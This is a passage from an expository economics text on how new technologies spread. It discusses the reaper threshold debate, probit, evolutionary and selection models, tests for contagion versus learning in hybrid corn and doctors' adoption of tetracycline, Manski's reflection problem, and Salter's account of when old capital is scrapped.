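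Olmstead drew a random sample from the McCormick company's sales ledgers and found that two or more people had bought a reaper together in 24 percent of sales in 1854 and 23 percent in 1859. He left out cases in which the second person was only guaranteeing the buyer's debt. For some agents in Wisconsin, Illinois and Iowa, the proportion was close to 40 percent. The ledgers do not record informal sharing or hiring, but other sources suggest that both took place. An 1852 commentator wrote of Midwestern farmers hiring reapers at 50 to 75 cents an acre, and an 1861 catalogue quoted a man who had used his machine on some fifteen other farms. The ledgers are better evidence, because manufacturers had an interest in printing such stories.

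Olmstead also questioned the assumed cost of owning a reaper. He cited an Illinois agricultural committee that expected one to last five years, and credit terms from 1860 that implied an interest rate of 29 percent. In the example above, cutting the machine's life from ten years to five raises the threshold from 40 acres to 67, and charging 29 percent interest as well raises it to 92. If costs were close to that high, very few Midwestern farmers could have justified buying a reaper to cut only their own grain.

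Two decades later, Olmstead and Rhode (1995), in *Beyond the Threshold*, examined a large body of new data on early buyers and found that surprisingly many were small farmers. They concluded that local markets and cooperative arrangements for reaping had helped the reaper spread quickly, and they doubted that a threshold for each farm was useful.

David answered that renting a reaper was difficult at the time. Grain on neighbouring farms ripens at about the same time, and a farmer whose turn comes last may lose part of his crop. Pomfret found no sign of a rental market in Ontario and argued that the layout of farms made it hard to move reapers between them, though he admitted that the case against cooperation was "far from proven". The American evidence lies somewhere between the case where sharing is impossible, in which David's threshold would apply exactly, and the case where sharing costs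 nothing, in which farm size would not matter.

Olmstead also objected that some farms may have had a large grain acreage because they had a reaper, rather than the other way around. An 1862 government report observed that farmers with reapers could sow more grain because they no longer feared being short of workers at harvest. Olmstead also criticized David for treating the reaper as a finished machine from the start. In his 2003 account, David gives some credit to an improved design that McCormick patented in 1845.

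David's case holds up best on the effect of wages. A reaper must cut enough grain to cover its cost, whether that grain belongs to one farmer or to four, and higher wages or a cheaper reaper lower the acreage required. Joint purchases alone do not explain the surge in sales, because their share was much the same in 1854 and 1859, although hiring may have become more common. But David's acreages are not a reliable guide to which farmers adopted, and his ranking of wages above farm size and design is uncertain.

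### Davies's two curves

Farm machinery suits the threshold model because acreage is easy to measure. Larger firms also tend to adopt industrial processes sooner. Thirtle and Ruttan describe a study of 167 firms and fourteen innovations in which Mansfield found that larger firms waited less time before using an innovation. The economist Stephen Davies pointed out a flaw in this comparison. If an industry of a few large firms happened to adopt its innovation faster than an industry of many small ones, the data would show an effect of size even if size made no difference within either industry.

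Davies's 1979 model is based on the payback period, the time a machine takes to earn back its cost. A firm adopts once it expects a payback period shorter than the longest it will accept. Both periods vary with the firm's size and other characteristics. As users and suppliers learn about the process, the expected payback shortens and more firms find it acceptable.

How this learning proceeds determines the shape of the curve. Davies assumed that cheap, simple innovations improve quickly at first and that the improvements then tail off, whereas expensive, complex ones keep improving at a steady pace. Let z be the share of adopters expressed in standard deviations on a normal curve, so that 10 percent is −1.28, 50 percent is 0 and 90 percent is +1.28. Then

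- for complex innovations, z = a + bt
- for simple innovations, z = a + b ln t

The first equation gives a symmetrical S-curve. The second gives a curve that climbs early and has a long upper tail. Suppose one innovation of each type reaches 10 percent of firms in year 4 and 50 percent in year 10. The complex one reaches 90 percent in year 16, because equal steps in z take equal numbers of years. The simple one reaches 90 percent in year 25, because equal steps in z multiply the elapsed time by the same factor, here 2.5.

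Davies tested the model on 22 process innovations in British industry. He classed eight as simple and seven as complex, and left seven unclassified. According to Thirtle and Ruttan, his curves tended to fit better than the logistic alone, and the fit got worse when he used the simple curve for a complex innovation or the complex curve for a simple one. This supports the distinction between the two types but is only modest evidence that differences between firms cause the delay. Thirtle and Ruttan note that an epidemic model in which some people learn of a product from advertising also produces a lopsided curve with a long upper tail.

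Davies then looked at why some innovations spread faster than others. More profitable innovations spread faster, as Mansfield had found, and so did those in growing industries and in labour-intensive ones. Diffusion was also faster where firms were more alike in size and expected profit. This result is better evidence for the probit model, which predicts it directly, whereas the simple epidemic model assumes that all firms are alike. Thirtle and Ruttan mainly criticise Davies for not modelling the learning itself and for taking changes in wages and machine prices as given.

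### Publicity or a lower price

Publicity speeds adoption in the epidemic model, but in a probit model it has no effect on people who would not profit from the technology. David therefore doubts the case for many demonstration programmes, which assume that the new method is better for everyone.

A subsidy raises adoption in a probit model, but the size of the effect depends on when it is offered. In the example of the 100-acre farms, a subsidy that lowers the threshold by 10 acres adds 1.7 percentage points to adoption when the threshold is 150 acres and 19 points when it is 110. The extra buyers are people for whom the machine, before the subsidy, costs more than it saves. A government would therefore need some further reason to pay for the subsidy, such as early sales helping manufacturers improve the machine for later buyers.

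Publicity can still have some effect if learning about a technology takes time or money. Thirtle and Ruttan recount an argument by the economist Lindner that larger farms will adopt sooner even when a new technique works equally well on every acre, because they can spread the cost of learning about it over a bigger crop. That cost is then part of the fixed cost c. If it adds $9 a year to the $18 cost of the reaper in the earlier example, the threshold rises from 40 acres to 60. Free advice that removed this cost would make the reaper worth buying for farms of 40 to 60 acres. It would not do so for a farmer with 20 acres, who would be helped more by a neighbour willing to cut his grain for a fee.

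## Evolutionary models: selection, search and imitation among firms

In a probit model, a farmer knows what a reaper costs and how much labour it saves, and he buys one as soon as it pays. In evolutionary models, a cheaper technique can take over an industry without any firm working out the best time to adopt it, because the firms that use it expand and firms with poor profits look for something better.

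The best-known version comes from the economists Richard Nelson and Sidney Winter (1982), in *An Evolutionary Theory of Economic Change*. They describe a firm as a bundle of routines, its settled ways of running machines, hiring staff, ordering materials and deciding how much to invest. Much of the knowledge behind a routine is tacit, as with a personal skill such as typing, so people can use it without being able to explain it fully. A routine is also a truce between employees whose interests differ. Supervisors spend much of their time correcting departures from it, and Nelson and Winter argue that these controls tend to block even apparent improvements, because a change that helps one department can easily disrupt another.

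Nelson (1995), in *Recent Evolutionary Theorizing About Economic Change*, describes how formal evolutionary models work. In each period, firms produce with their current techniques and equipment. The market then sets a price. That price and each firm's costs determine its profit, and an investment rule uses the profit to determine how much the firm grows or shrinks. Firms also search for better techniques, partly by watching their competitors, and what they find depends on luck. They start the next period with their new techniques and sizes.

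### Where the delay comes from

A firm that is doing well has little reason to look for a new technique. Levitt and March (1988), in *Organizational Learning*, describe organizations as more likely to repeat a routine after it has met a target and less likely after it has failed. If the target is modest, an inferior technique can meet it for years. Nelson and Winter expect a firm to start searching once its revenue no longer covers its costs, although some will decide the bad times are temporary and carry on as before.

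This mechanism can make the hazard rate rise without contagion. While the new technique produces only a small share of the industry's output, it hardly affects the price, and firms using the old technique earn as much as before. As the users expand, the price falls, and more of the remaining firms miss their profit targets and start to search. The delay before firms search is shorter where they run permanent research departments that follow rivals' work whether or not profits are good.

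Copying takes more time. An imitator usually cannot see inside its rival's plant, so it has to fill the gaps in its knowledge by experiment and ends up with what Nelson and Winter call a mutation of the original. The delay varies widely. If a product combines standard parts in a new way, a competitor can take it apart and copy it almost at once. At the other extreme, so much of the knowledge is tacit that even the original firm may fail to repeat its success in a second plant. Even the right machine may not be enough: Nelson and Winter quote the scientist and philosopher Michael Polanyi, who watched a new machine for blowing light bulbs in Hungary fail for a whole year to make one flawless bulb, while its exact counterpart worked well in Germany.

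The successful firm also needs time to grow. It can copy its own working plant, and a few experienced employees can teach a new workforce a great deal, but someone has to train their replacements. Meanwhile, firms that never find a better technique may survive for a long time. Nelson and Winter expect them to shrink in steps, each time a large machine wears out and they cannot afford to replace it. The industry's adoption curve can therefore have a long upper tail even after every firm still looking for the new technique has found it.

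### An S-curve from growth alone

Growth can produce an S-curve even if no firm ever changes its technique. Let x₁ be the output that firms make with the cheaper technique and x₂ the output they make with the old one, and let these grow at yearly rates g₁ and g₂. If s is the cheaper technique's share of total output, the odds s/(1 − s) are simply x₁/x₂. That ratio grows at the difference between the two rates, so

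d/dt ln[s/(1 − s)] = g₁ − g₂

If g₁ − g₂ is constant, the log-odds follow a straight line and the share follows a logistic curve with slope b = g₁ − g₂.

Profit enters through the investment rule. Suppose all firms sell at the same price p, their unit costs are c₁ and c₂, equipment for one unit of yearly output costs k, and firms reinvest a fraction f of their profits. A firm with unit cost c then grows at f(p − c)/k, and

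g₁ − g₂ = f(c₂ − c₁)/k

The price cancels out, so the speed depends only on the cost gap, the rate of reinvestment and the cost of equipment. For example, suppose equipment costs $1 per unit of yearly output and firms reinvest half their profits.

| Cost gap per unit | Growth advantage (percentage points a year) | 10–90 time |
|---|---|---|
| 10 cents | 5 | 88 years |
| 20 cents | 10 | 44 years |
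| 40 cents | 20 | 22 years |
| 60 cents | 30 | 15 years |

In the first row, unit costs are 80 and 90 cents. At a price of 90 cents, firms with the cheaper technique grow by 5 percent a year and the others do not grow. Once expansion has pushed the price down to 80 cents, the cheaper firms stop growing and the others shrink by 5 percent a year. The calculation assumes that losses shrink a firm as fast as equal profits enlarge it. If loss-making firms closed instead, the last part of the curve would be steeper.

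Growth alone is too slow to explain most of the histories in the earlier sections. The largest group in Grübler's collection had 10–90 times of fifteen to thirty years, which would require a sustained growth advantage of 15 to 29 percentage points a year. Hybrid corn spread in Iowa as existing farmers changed their seed. With a slope of 1.02, growth alone would have required the farms that planted it to expand 102 percentage points a year faster than the rest.

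### Adding imitation

Now let firms switch as well. Suppose that in any year a firm using the old technique has a chance ms of copying the new one, where m is a constant, so that copying becomes more likely as the technique's share grows. Switching adds ms(1 − s) to the yearly growth of the share, and the two effects together give

ds/dt = (g₁ − g₂ + m)s(1 − s)

The slope is the sum of the growth advantage and the imitation rate, m. A growth advantage of 5 percentage points with m = 0.25 gives a 10–90 time of 15 years, the same curve as a growth advantage of 30 points with no imitation. With imitation, however, most of the old firms may still be in business, using the new technique, whereas with growth alone they have lost nearly all of their market.

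Firms may also find the technique by their own search, regardless of how many others use it. If each firm using the old technique has a constant chance μ of doing so each year, and nobody copies, then

ds/dt = [μ + (g₁ − g₂)s](1 − s)

This is the Bass equation, with μ in place of p and the growth advantage in place of q. Faster growth among existing users could therefore produce a value of q that a marketing analyst would attribute to their influence on others. Search speeds diffusion considerably when selection is slow. With a growth advantage of 5 percentage points, a 2 percent yearly chance of finding the technique cuts the 10–90 time from 88 years to 45.

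### The logistic law and the logistic curve

Metcalfe generalizes the derivation to any number of techniques. If technique i has share sᵢ and output growing at gᵢ, and the output of all the other techniques together grows at h, then

dsᵢ/dt = sᵢ(1 − sᵢ)(gᵢ − h)

He calls this the logistic law. It holds whatever the growth rates are and however they change, but the logistic curve appears only if there are two techniques and each grows at a constant rate. With three techniques, h changes even if every growth rate is constant, because the fastest-growing technique makes up more and more of the competition.

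Suppose technique A has 90 percent of output and does not grow, B has 9 percent and grows at 10 percent a year, and C has 1 percent and grows at 20 percent a year. B's share rises to 32 percent after about 22 years, then falls to 6 percent by year 50. B follows the logistic law throughout, but its curve is a hump. An analyst who fitted a logistic curve to B's first fifteen years would have forecast continued growth.

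No data could contradict the logistic law, since it follows from the definition of a share. Foster (2021), in *In search of a suitable heuristic for evolutionary economics*, makes the same point about the Price equation, which biologists use to describe evolution and which is closely related to the logistic law. He calls it a tautology. Metcalfe would not disagree, since he thinks the main task of a diffusion theory is to explain why growth rates differ. But Foster also argues that selection models assume a fixed set of rivals competing for a fixed market, whereas in a real economy people deliberately create new techniques and new markets before the old contest is over. The arrival of C in the example shows how much this can matter.

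### Firms that bet differently

In the derivations so far, the new technology is better from the start. Silverberg, Dosi and Orsenigo (1988), in *Innovation, Diversity and Diffusion*, built a model in which it becomes better only with use. The new technology has more potential than the old one but is less productive at first. A firm gets better at the new technology by operating it, and some of what it learns spreads to other firms for free. Firms can run both technologies at once and use profits from the old one to pay for practice with the new.

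Each firm follows an investment rule based on its own expectations, and its market share grows or shrinks according to how competitive it is compared with the industry average. A firm that expects to learn a lot or values a head start highly will invest early, while a more sceptical firm waits. Suppose the old technology costs 90 cents a unit, and the new one costs $1 for a beginner and 70 cents for an expert. A pioneer at first spends 10 cents more per unit than it did with the old technology, and later spends 20 cents less. But if its knowledge leaks quickly, a rival that waited might start at 75 cents without paying the pioneer's early extra costs.

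Pioneers can therefore win or lose, depending on how fast they learn and how much of what they learn spreads to other firms. In the simulations, firms gained and lost market share in complicated patterns, but the industry's adoption curve was consistently close to a logistic. Silverberg and colleagues argue that uncertainty keeps firms' behaviour varied, because nobody can show in advance whether adopting early or late is more rational. If every firm had the same expectations, they might all wait, and as Nelson points out, the better technology would then never realize its potential.

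According to *Apresentação* (Porcile Meirelles, 2012), an introduction to a reprint of the article, the technology in the model spreads mainly through imitation if followers can catch up quickly. If the knowledge is tacit, builds on earlier experience and is easy to keep private, the leaders grow and take over the market before the others can learn.

### How strongly markets select

Economists can separate the two routes by following individual firms. They usually measure productivity, since few surveys record each firm's techniques. They split an industry's productivity growth into a within-firm part, from firms becoming more productive, and a between-firm part, from more productive firms gaining share. Suppose two firms have the same number of workers, and A makes 120 units per worker while B makes 100. A year later, A still makes 120 but has 60 percent of the workers, and B makes 110.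 The industry average has risen from 110 to 116. B's improvement, weighted by its average share of 45 percent, accounts for 4.5 of the 6 units, and the shift of workers to A accounts for the other 1.5.

Dosi, Moschella and colleagues (2015), in *Productivity, market selection and corporate growth*, made this calculation for about 36,000 manufacturing firms between 2000 and 2007. In the median industry, the between-firm part was 10 percent of productivity growth in France, 9 percent in the United States, 6 percent in Britain and −1 percent in Germany. A negative figure means that workers moved towards less productive firms. Results for the same industry also differed between countries. In textiles, the between-firm part was 57 percent in France and negative in the other three.

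Earlier studies reached similar results, although the method affects the figures. Bottazzi, Dosi and colleagues, in *Corporate performances and market selection*, report that Disney and colleagues found a negative between-firm part in Britain. Baldwin and Gu found that shifts of employment between continuing plants in Canada made a negligible to moderate contribution after 1979. They got a negative figure in most industries when they used a formula that Griliches had helped to devise.

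These figures do not measure imitation directly, because the within-firm part includes every kind of improvement, from copying a rival's process to retraining staff. The calculation by Dosi and colleagues also leaves out firms that enter or close, and it measures share by employment, so a firm that sells more with the same workforce does not count as growing.

### Does profit turn into growth?

The selection derivation depends on profitable firms expanding, but there is good evidence that they often do not. Bottazzi and colleagues followed French and Italian manufacturers with at least twenty employees from around 1990 to 2004. More productive firms were persistently more profitable, but productivity and profitability were at most weakly related to growth.

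Dosi and colleagues found a somewhat stronger link by allowing for effects that take a year to appear and for lasting differences between firms. Productivity accounted for 14 to 19 percent of the variation in sales growth in the median industry of each country. Almost all of this came from changes in productivity rather than its level. Their typical estimates imply that a firm whose productivity rises by 10 percent grows about 2 percentage points faster that year. If its productivity then stays at the new level, its growth returns to normal the next year, leaving sales about 2 percent higher than they would otherwise have been. In the derivation, a lasting cost advantage would instead let the firm pull further ahead every year.

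This is a serious problem for any model in which a technology spreads only through the growth of the firms that use it. It is less serious for Nelson and Winter's model, in which firms can also change their routines. Nelson contrasts firms in this respect with organisms, which are stuck with their genes. The figures may also understate the effect of competition. If a rival's expansion pushes a firm into losses and the firm responds by copying the rival's process, the whole improvement counts as within-firm, although competition forced it.

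The productivity figures are based on the value of what a firm produces, so a firm that passes its savings on to customers to win sales looks less productive than one that keeps its prices high. Bottazzi and colleagues cite work by Lucia Foster and others in which physical productivity and the ability to charge higher margins moved in opposite directions. The data may therefore miss some of the selection in favour of low-cost firms. Even so, Dosi and colleagues expect that the influences they could not measure made the link between productivity and growth look stronger than it is.

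Nelson and Winter suggest why a profitable firm might not expand. Its best people may have skills they cannot teach, or may not want to reveal how easy their jobs are. Taking them out of a busy plant can also cost more than a second plant would earn. The formal models leave out these obstacles and assume that a firm can copy its own plant perfectly.

Selection could still work by driving weaker firms out of business. Dosi, Pugliese and Santoleri (2017), in *Growth and survival of the 'fitter'*, studied new American firms and found that the more productive ones were more likely to survive. Profitability made no significant difference, and productivity and profitability together explained only a modest part of the variation in exit rates. Market selection was stronger in services, in low-technology industries and in industries not dominated by a few large firms. Nelson adds that selection by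 profit does not suit fields such as medicine and defence, where professional judgement and politics largely decide which techniques survive.

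## Telling contagion, social influence and learning apart

Two S-curves that fit a logistic equally well can differ in when and how sharply growth speeds up. Young (2009), in *Innovation Diffusion in Heterogeneous Populations*, asked whether such details reveal why a technology spread. Earlier models usually treated people as identical or assumed their differences followed a convenient formula. Young let people differ in almost any way and worked out which features of the curve hold regardless. His equations assume a large population whose members meet at random.

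### Delay and contagion

The simplest reason for slow adoption is that people put things off. If everyone has the same hazard rate λ, the share of users P grows by

dP/dt = λ(1 − P)

With a constant hazard, growth always slows, and differences between people make the slowdown sharper. Suppose half the population has a hazard of 50 percent a year and the other half 10 percent. Adoption starts at a rate of 30 percentage points a year. After two years, most of the faster half have adopted, the average hazard among the remaining non-adopters has fallen to 22 percent, and growth has fallen to 13 points a year. Pure delay therefore cannot explain a curve that accelerates at any point.

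For contagion, Young used the hazard from the Bass model, p + qP, where p is influence from outside and q is influence from existing users. If people differ in both, then

dP/dt = (p̄ + q̄P)(1 − P)

where p̄ and q̄ are averages among those who have not yet adopted. Dividing by P(1 − P) gives

(dP/dt) / [P(1 − P)] = q̄ + p̄/P

Young proves that the ratio of growth to P(1 − P), where P is the share of people who have adopted, must keep falling, because outside influence shrinks relative to the number of users and the people who adopt most readily leave the pool first. P(1 − P) peaks when P is one half. After that, both the ratio and P(1 − P) fall, so growth, which is their product, also falls and adoption cannot accelerate beyond 50 percent.

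The ratio is also the slope of the log-odds of adoption. If we plot the log-odds against time, as Griliches did for hybrid corn, contagion among varied people gives a line that bends downwards. The line is straight in the limiting case where everyone is alike and nobody hears of the seed from outside.

This condition is much stricter than being S-shaped. Young plots the curve for dP/dt = P^1.2(1 − P) beside a Bass curve, and the two look very similar. But contagion could not produce the first curve in any mix of people, because dividing its equation by P(1 − P) leaves P^0.2, which rises throughout, and because the curve's growth peaks at 55 percent adoption.

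### Thresholds and learning

People may also wait until enough others have adopted, for fear of standing out or because they take popularity as a recommendation. In the social threshold model, each person adopts once the share of users reaches some personal level. Let F(P) be the proportion of people whose threshold is P or lower, and let λ be the rate at which they act once it has been passed. Then

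dP/dt = λ[F(P) − P]

The process needs some people, F(0), who will adopt even if nobody else has. Differentiating and dividing by dP/dt gives the rate at which growth itself is growing:

(d²P/dt²) / (dP/dt) = λ[f(P) − 1]

Here f(P) is the density of thresholds at P, or how concentrated people's thresholds are around that point. If f starts below 1, growth slows from the beginning. If f starts above 1, growth accelerates because each group of adopters pushes a larger group past their thresholds. It accelerates faster than exponentially as long as f is also rising, as it does on the left side of a bell curve.

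In both of Young's examples, about 16 percent of people will adopt even if no one else has. When the average threshold is 50 percent and the standard deviation is 50 points, the density of thresholds, f, never reaches 1, so growth never accelerates and adoption stalls at half the population. When the average is 10 percent and the standard deviation is 10 points, growth accelerates faster than exponentially until a tenth of the population has adopted, then accelerates more gently until about 27 percent have, and the technology eventually reaches almost everyone.

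In the learning model, people care about how well the technology has worked for others, regardless of how popular it is. Suppose a farmer needs 5 extra bushels an acre to cover the cost of a new seed but expects only 3, and gives that guess as much weight as four harvests. If the seed really yields 6 extra bushels, he needs to hear about roughly eight typical harvests before his estimate reaches 5. If it yields 7, he needs only four. Farmers who are more pessimistic or more stubborn need more evidence, and those who talk to fewer users take longer to get it.

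Each user goes on producing results, so the evidence available at time t is the sum of all past use, R(t) = ∫₀ᵗ P ds. If F(R) is the proportion of people whom that much evidence would convince, then

dP/dt = λ[F(R) − P]

At first there are no results, so only the optimists adopt. Growth always slows at first because fewer optimists remain and the few early users have produced little evidence to convince anyone else. It may accelerate later, possibly faster than exponentially, once enough evidence has built up to persuade most of the population.

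### Back to hybrid corn

Young illustrated his method with the adoption dates that Ryan and Gross collected in Iowa. Corn does not quite fit the learning model as it stands, because farmers see only one harvest a year. When results arrive in batches, the initial slowdown need not appear. Griliches's data show very strong acceleration in the early years, which Young considers consistent with this kind of learning.

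Iowa's corn acreage illustrates the test for contagion, which requires the log-odds of adoption to rise by less each year. Hybrids covered 6 percent of the acreage in 1935, Griliches's fitted curve passes 10 percent in 1936, and the share rose by 21 percentage points in 1937. On these figures, the log-odds rose by 0.55 in 1936 and by 1.40 in 1937, so they fail the test. They would also fail it for any other 1936 share below about 16 percent.

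This counts against simple contagion, but it is poor evidence that farmers were learning from one another, because they had all just seen the same results in the drought of 1936. Some of the new acreage also came from existing users enlarging their trial plots.

Young himself says the method is "not an identification strategy" and does not replace good data on individuals. The models differ most at the start of a curve, when there is the least data. For example, 1 percent of the 259 farmers Ryan and Gross interviewed is fewer than three people.

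His restrictions also do not apply to probit models, in which the curve depends on how the price falls as well as on how people differ, so it can take almost any rising shape. A sudden price cut alone could therefore produce a curve that breaks the rule for contagion.

### Doctors and a new antibiotic

The best-known evidence for contagion came from data on individuals. In *Medical Innovation* (1966), the sociologists James Coleman, Elihu Katz and Herbert Menzel studied how doctors in four small Illinois cities took up tetracycline, an antibiotic launched in November 1953. Interviewers asked 228 doctors whom they turned to for advice and whom they discussed medicine with. Prescription records showed when each of 125 general practitioners first prescribed the drug.

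Burt (1987) recounts in *Social Contagion and Innovation* that doctors who discussed cases or shared advice tended to start prescribing a new drug at about the same time. Granovetter (1973) reports in *The Strength of Weak Ties* that doctors whom colleagues named more often adopted it substantially earlier. Coleman and his co-authors argued that doctors who were uncertain about the choice had decided by talking to each other.

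Burt reanalysed the data and found that contagion was not the main cause of adoption. The contagion he did find was between doctors with similar ties to the rest of the profession, who might therefore be competing for status, rather than between doctors who talked to each other.

Van den Bulte and Lilien (2001), in *Medical Innovation Revisited*, doubted that there had been any contagion. Tetracycline closely resembled antibiotics already in use, and doctors could soon see whether it worked. Lederle, the first company to sell it, budgeted for 105 mailings to every doctor in the United States in the first year. Of the adopters questioned, 57 percent credited company salesmen with the original influence and only 7 percent credited colleagues. Colleagues mattered more as the final source of information, named by 28 percent of doctors, compared with 5 percent for salesmen. The original study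 had begun as research for the drug company Pfizer on whether its advertising worked, but the published analysis left advertising out.

Van den Bulte and Lilien modelled each doctor's chance of adopting in a given month, using his age, reading habits and attitude to science, and the share of his contacts who had already adopted. They then added the number of advertising pages in three medical magazines, assuming the effect of past advertising faded by a quarter each month. They tried two kinds of contact, each measured in two ways. The table gives the estimated effect of contacts' adoption on the log-odds that a doctor would adopt.

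| Contacts | Without advertising | With advertising |
|---|---|---|
| Colleagues he talked to | 0.64 | −0.16 |
| Colleagues he talked to (Burt's measure) | 1.18 | 0.53 |
| Colleagues in a similar position | 0.98 | −0.44 |
| Colleagues in a similar position (Burt's measure) | 0.81 | 0.03 |

When the model leaves out advertising, all four effects are statistically significant, and a doctor whose contacts had all adopted had two to three times the odds of adopting of one whose contacts had not. None of the effects is significant once advertising is included. At its peak, Lederle's advertising multiplied the odds of adopting by about 3.5 compared with no advertising.

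The advertising figure was the same for every doctor in a given month and rose steadily through most of the first year, so its estimated effect would include that of anything else that made the drug more attractive over that time. The firmer result is that, within any one month, doctors with more adopting contacts were not significantly more likely to start prescribing the drug. This doesn't rule out some contagion, because an effect of 0.53, though not significant in a sample of 121 doctors, would raise the odds of starting by 70 percent. Van den Bulte and Lilien also concede that their model could miss colleagues' influence if advertising made doctors aware of the drug and colleagues then persuaded them to use it.

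A later reanalysis, which gave each city and month its own baseline, concluded that doctors' networks did contribute to adoption and that the result on marketing was misleading. *Opinion Leadership and Social Contagion in New Product Diffusion* (Iyengar and colleagues, 2011) used better data on another new drug, including records of the sales calls made to each doctor, and found contagion between doctors even after allowing for marketing. Doctors probably do influence one another, but the tetracycline data are weak evidence of it.

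### The reflection problem

The original researchers could have measured advertising, but the economist Charles Manski showed that the problem can be harder to solve than a missing measurement. People in the same group often behave alike, and in *Identification of Endogenous Social Effects* Manski asked when data on their behaviour can show that they are influencing each other. He compared the difficulty to watching a person and his reflection in a mirror. Someone who did not know how mirrors work could not tell which was making the other move.

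Suppose the acreage y that a farmer plants with a new crop depends on his own schooling z, the average schooling z̄ in his village and the average acreage ȳ there:

y = a + ηz + γz̄ + βȳ

The coefficient β measures what Manski calls an endogenous effect, in which farmers respond to what their neighbours do. The coefficient γ measures a contextual effect, in which they respond to what their neighbours are like. Educated neighbours might, for instance, explain the instructions on a packet of seed without planting any themselves. Averaging the equation over the village and solving for ȳ gives

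ȳ = [a + (η + γ)z̄] / (1 − β)

so average acreage is itself determined by average schooling. Putting this back into the first equation leaves

y = a/(1 − β) + ηz + [(γ + βη)/(1 − β)]z̄

A regression can estimate η and the whole coefficient on z̄, but it cannot split that coefficient into β and γ. If both estimates equal 1, β = 0.5 with no contextual effect fits the data exactly as well as γ = 1 with no endogenous effect. The difference matters to anyone promoting the crop, because a subsidy that directly adds one acre per farm would raise the average by two acres in the first case, as farmers responded to each other, and by one acre in the second.

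A larger sample of farmers would not help, because the two explanations predict the same data. Assuming that γ is zero does not always help either. *Identification of Endogenous Social Effects* shows that β cannot be recovered if average schooling is the same in every village, or if everyone within a village has the same schooling. The equation also leaves out shared soil, weather and salesmen, which can make neighbours behave alike even if they do not influence each other.

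Knowing the order of events removes part of the difficulty. Van den Bulte and Lilien related each doctor's decision to what his contacts had done by the previous month, so his decision could not have caused their behaviour. But a salesman who visited the contacts in March and the doctor in April would produce the same pattern.

### Following firms and farmers

Karshenas and Stoneman (1993), in *Rank, Stock, Order, and Epidemic Effects*, compare several theories in a single model. They used data on British engineering firms and computer numerically controlled machine tools, which cut metal under program control. Their duration model estimates how a firm's hazard rate depends on its own characteristics and on conditions at the time. With this method, researchers can compare a large firm with a small one facing the same prices in the same year, which they can't do with an adoption curve because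 it shows only the total for each year.

They tested for four effects. Rank effects come from the differences between firms that probit models use to explain adoption, and epidemic effects come from learning as the technology spreads. Stock effects arise if a machine is worth less to a firm when more rivals have it, and order effects arise if it is worth less to firms that adopt later. They found strong evidence for rank and epidemic effects but little for stock or order effects. Firm size, industry growth, the cost of the machines and expected changes in that cost also affected adoption. Evidence for stock and order effects remained scarce until *Rank, Stock, Order and Epidemic Effects of Technology Adoption* (2009) reported some in a study of banks' overdraft programmes.

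The results for machine tools make it hard to defend either a pure epidemic model or a pure probit model. The finding on firm size is more secure than the one on learning, because size differs between firms at any one date. Anything missing from the model that made the machines more useful each year, such as better programs, would raise the hazard of adoption over time, just as learning would.

Timothy Conley and Christopher Udry (2010), in *Learning about a New Technology*, looked for learning more directly. In part of southern Ghana, farmers who had long grown maize and cassava were taking up pineapple for export and did not know how much fertilizer it needed. Conley and Udry tracked the farmers' inputs and harvests and asked them whom they talked to about farming. Farmers plant pineapple at different times of year, so a farmer can hear how a neighbour's crop did before he fertilizes his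 own.

Conley and Udry tested for learning by looking at how farmers responded when a contact earned unexpectedly high profits. A farmer who was learning should move his fertilizer use towards the contact's, whether that meant using more or less. Farmers did so, and novices responded more than experienced growers. The comparison allowed for growing conditions on nearby plots, which might otherwise have pushed neighbours in the same direction. Conley and Udry then applied the same test to maize and cassava, which farmers already knew how to grow, and found no such response.

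A shared salesman or a spell of good weather could hardly produce this whole pattern, so it is much better evidence of learning than similar adoption dates. But the pattern concerns how farmers used fertilizer on pineapple, and a farmer can learn that from a neighbour even if he planted the crop for some other reason.

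## Old capital and the electrification of factories

A firm that fully understands a new machine and is large enough to use it may still do better to keep its old one, because the old one is already paid for. The economist Wilfred Salter developed this explanation in his 1960 book *Productivity and Technical Change*. According to Harcourt, in *The Systemic Downside of Flexible Labour Market Regimes*, Salter asked how the latest machinery and much older machinery could operate side by side in the same industry. He argued that old machinery is worth running as long as its revenue covers its running costs, such as wages, fuel and materials. New machinery is worth installing only if the firm expects its revenue to cover the cost of the capital as well.

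### When to scrap a working machine

Suppose an old machine costs 80 cents per unit to run. A new one costs 60 cents per unit to run, and its purchase price, spread with interest over its lifetime output, adds another 30. Replacing the old machine would raise the cost of a unit from 80 cents to 90, so the owner should keep it, although the new one is a quarter cheaper to run. If the price of the new machine later halves, its full cost falls to 60 + 15 = 75 cents per unit, and the owner should scrap the old machine even if it still works perfectly.

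The price the established firm paid for its old machine does not matter, because replacing the machine would not recover that money. Someone building a new factory has to buy a machine either way. If the old type also costs 30 cents a unit in capital, the newcomer compares a total of 110 cents a unit for the old type with 90 for the new, and will buy the new type years before the established firm does. The same comparison applies to old software, with the cost of rewriting it in place of the price of a machine.

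Competition can force an owner to close an old plant even if the owner never calculates whether to replace it. Førsund and Hjalmarsson (2008) explain in *Dynamic Analysis of Structural Change and Productivity Measurement* that investors add new plants when the market price covers both running and capital costs, and that the extra output lowers the price. Suppose the old plant's running cost is 80 cents a unit. If a new plant's full cost is 90 cents, the price tends to settle there, and the old plant still earns 10 cents a unit above its running cost. If the full cost of a new plant falls to 75 cents, the old plant loses 5 cents on each unit and closes.

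The rule also determines how long equipment stays in use. Let v be the running cost of the newest plant and k its capital cost per unit, and suppose that the running cost of newly built plants falls at a rate g each year. A plant built T years ago then costs ve^(gT) to run, and its owner should close it when this reaches v + k. Its working life is therefore

T = ln[(v + k)/v] / g

With v at 60 cents, k at 30 cents and g at 2 percent, plants last 20 years. If k is 15 cents, they last 11 years. The formula is a simplification because it treats k as independent of plant life. Owners who expect a shorter life must recover the purchase price sooner, which raises k.

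### How equipment life limits speed

Economists call equipment built at one date a capital vintage. If a technology can enter an industry only through new vintages, it cannot spread faster than the industry builds new capacity. Suppose an industry of constant size replaces every plant after thirty years, so that a thirtieth of its capacity is new each year. Even if every new plant used the technology from the start, the technology would take 24 years to spread from 10 to 90 percent of capacity.

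That path would be a straight line, but it becomes an S-curve if the people building new plants also take time to switch. In the table, the technology's share of new plants rises steadily from zero to 100 percent over twenty years.

| Year | Share of new plants | Share of all capacity |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 25% | 2% |
| 10 | 50% | 8% |
| 15 | 75% | 19% |
| 20 | 100% | 33% |
| 30 | 100% | 67% |
| 40 | 100% | 92% |
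| 50 | 100% | 100% |

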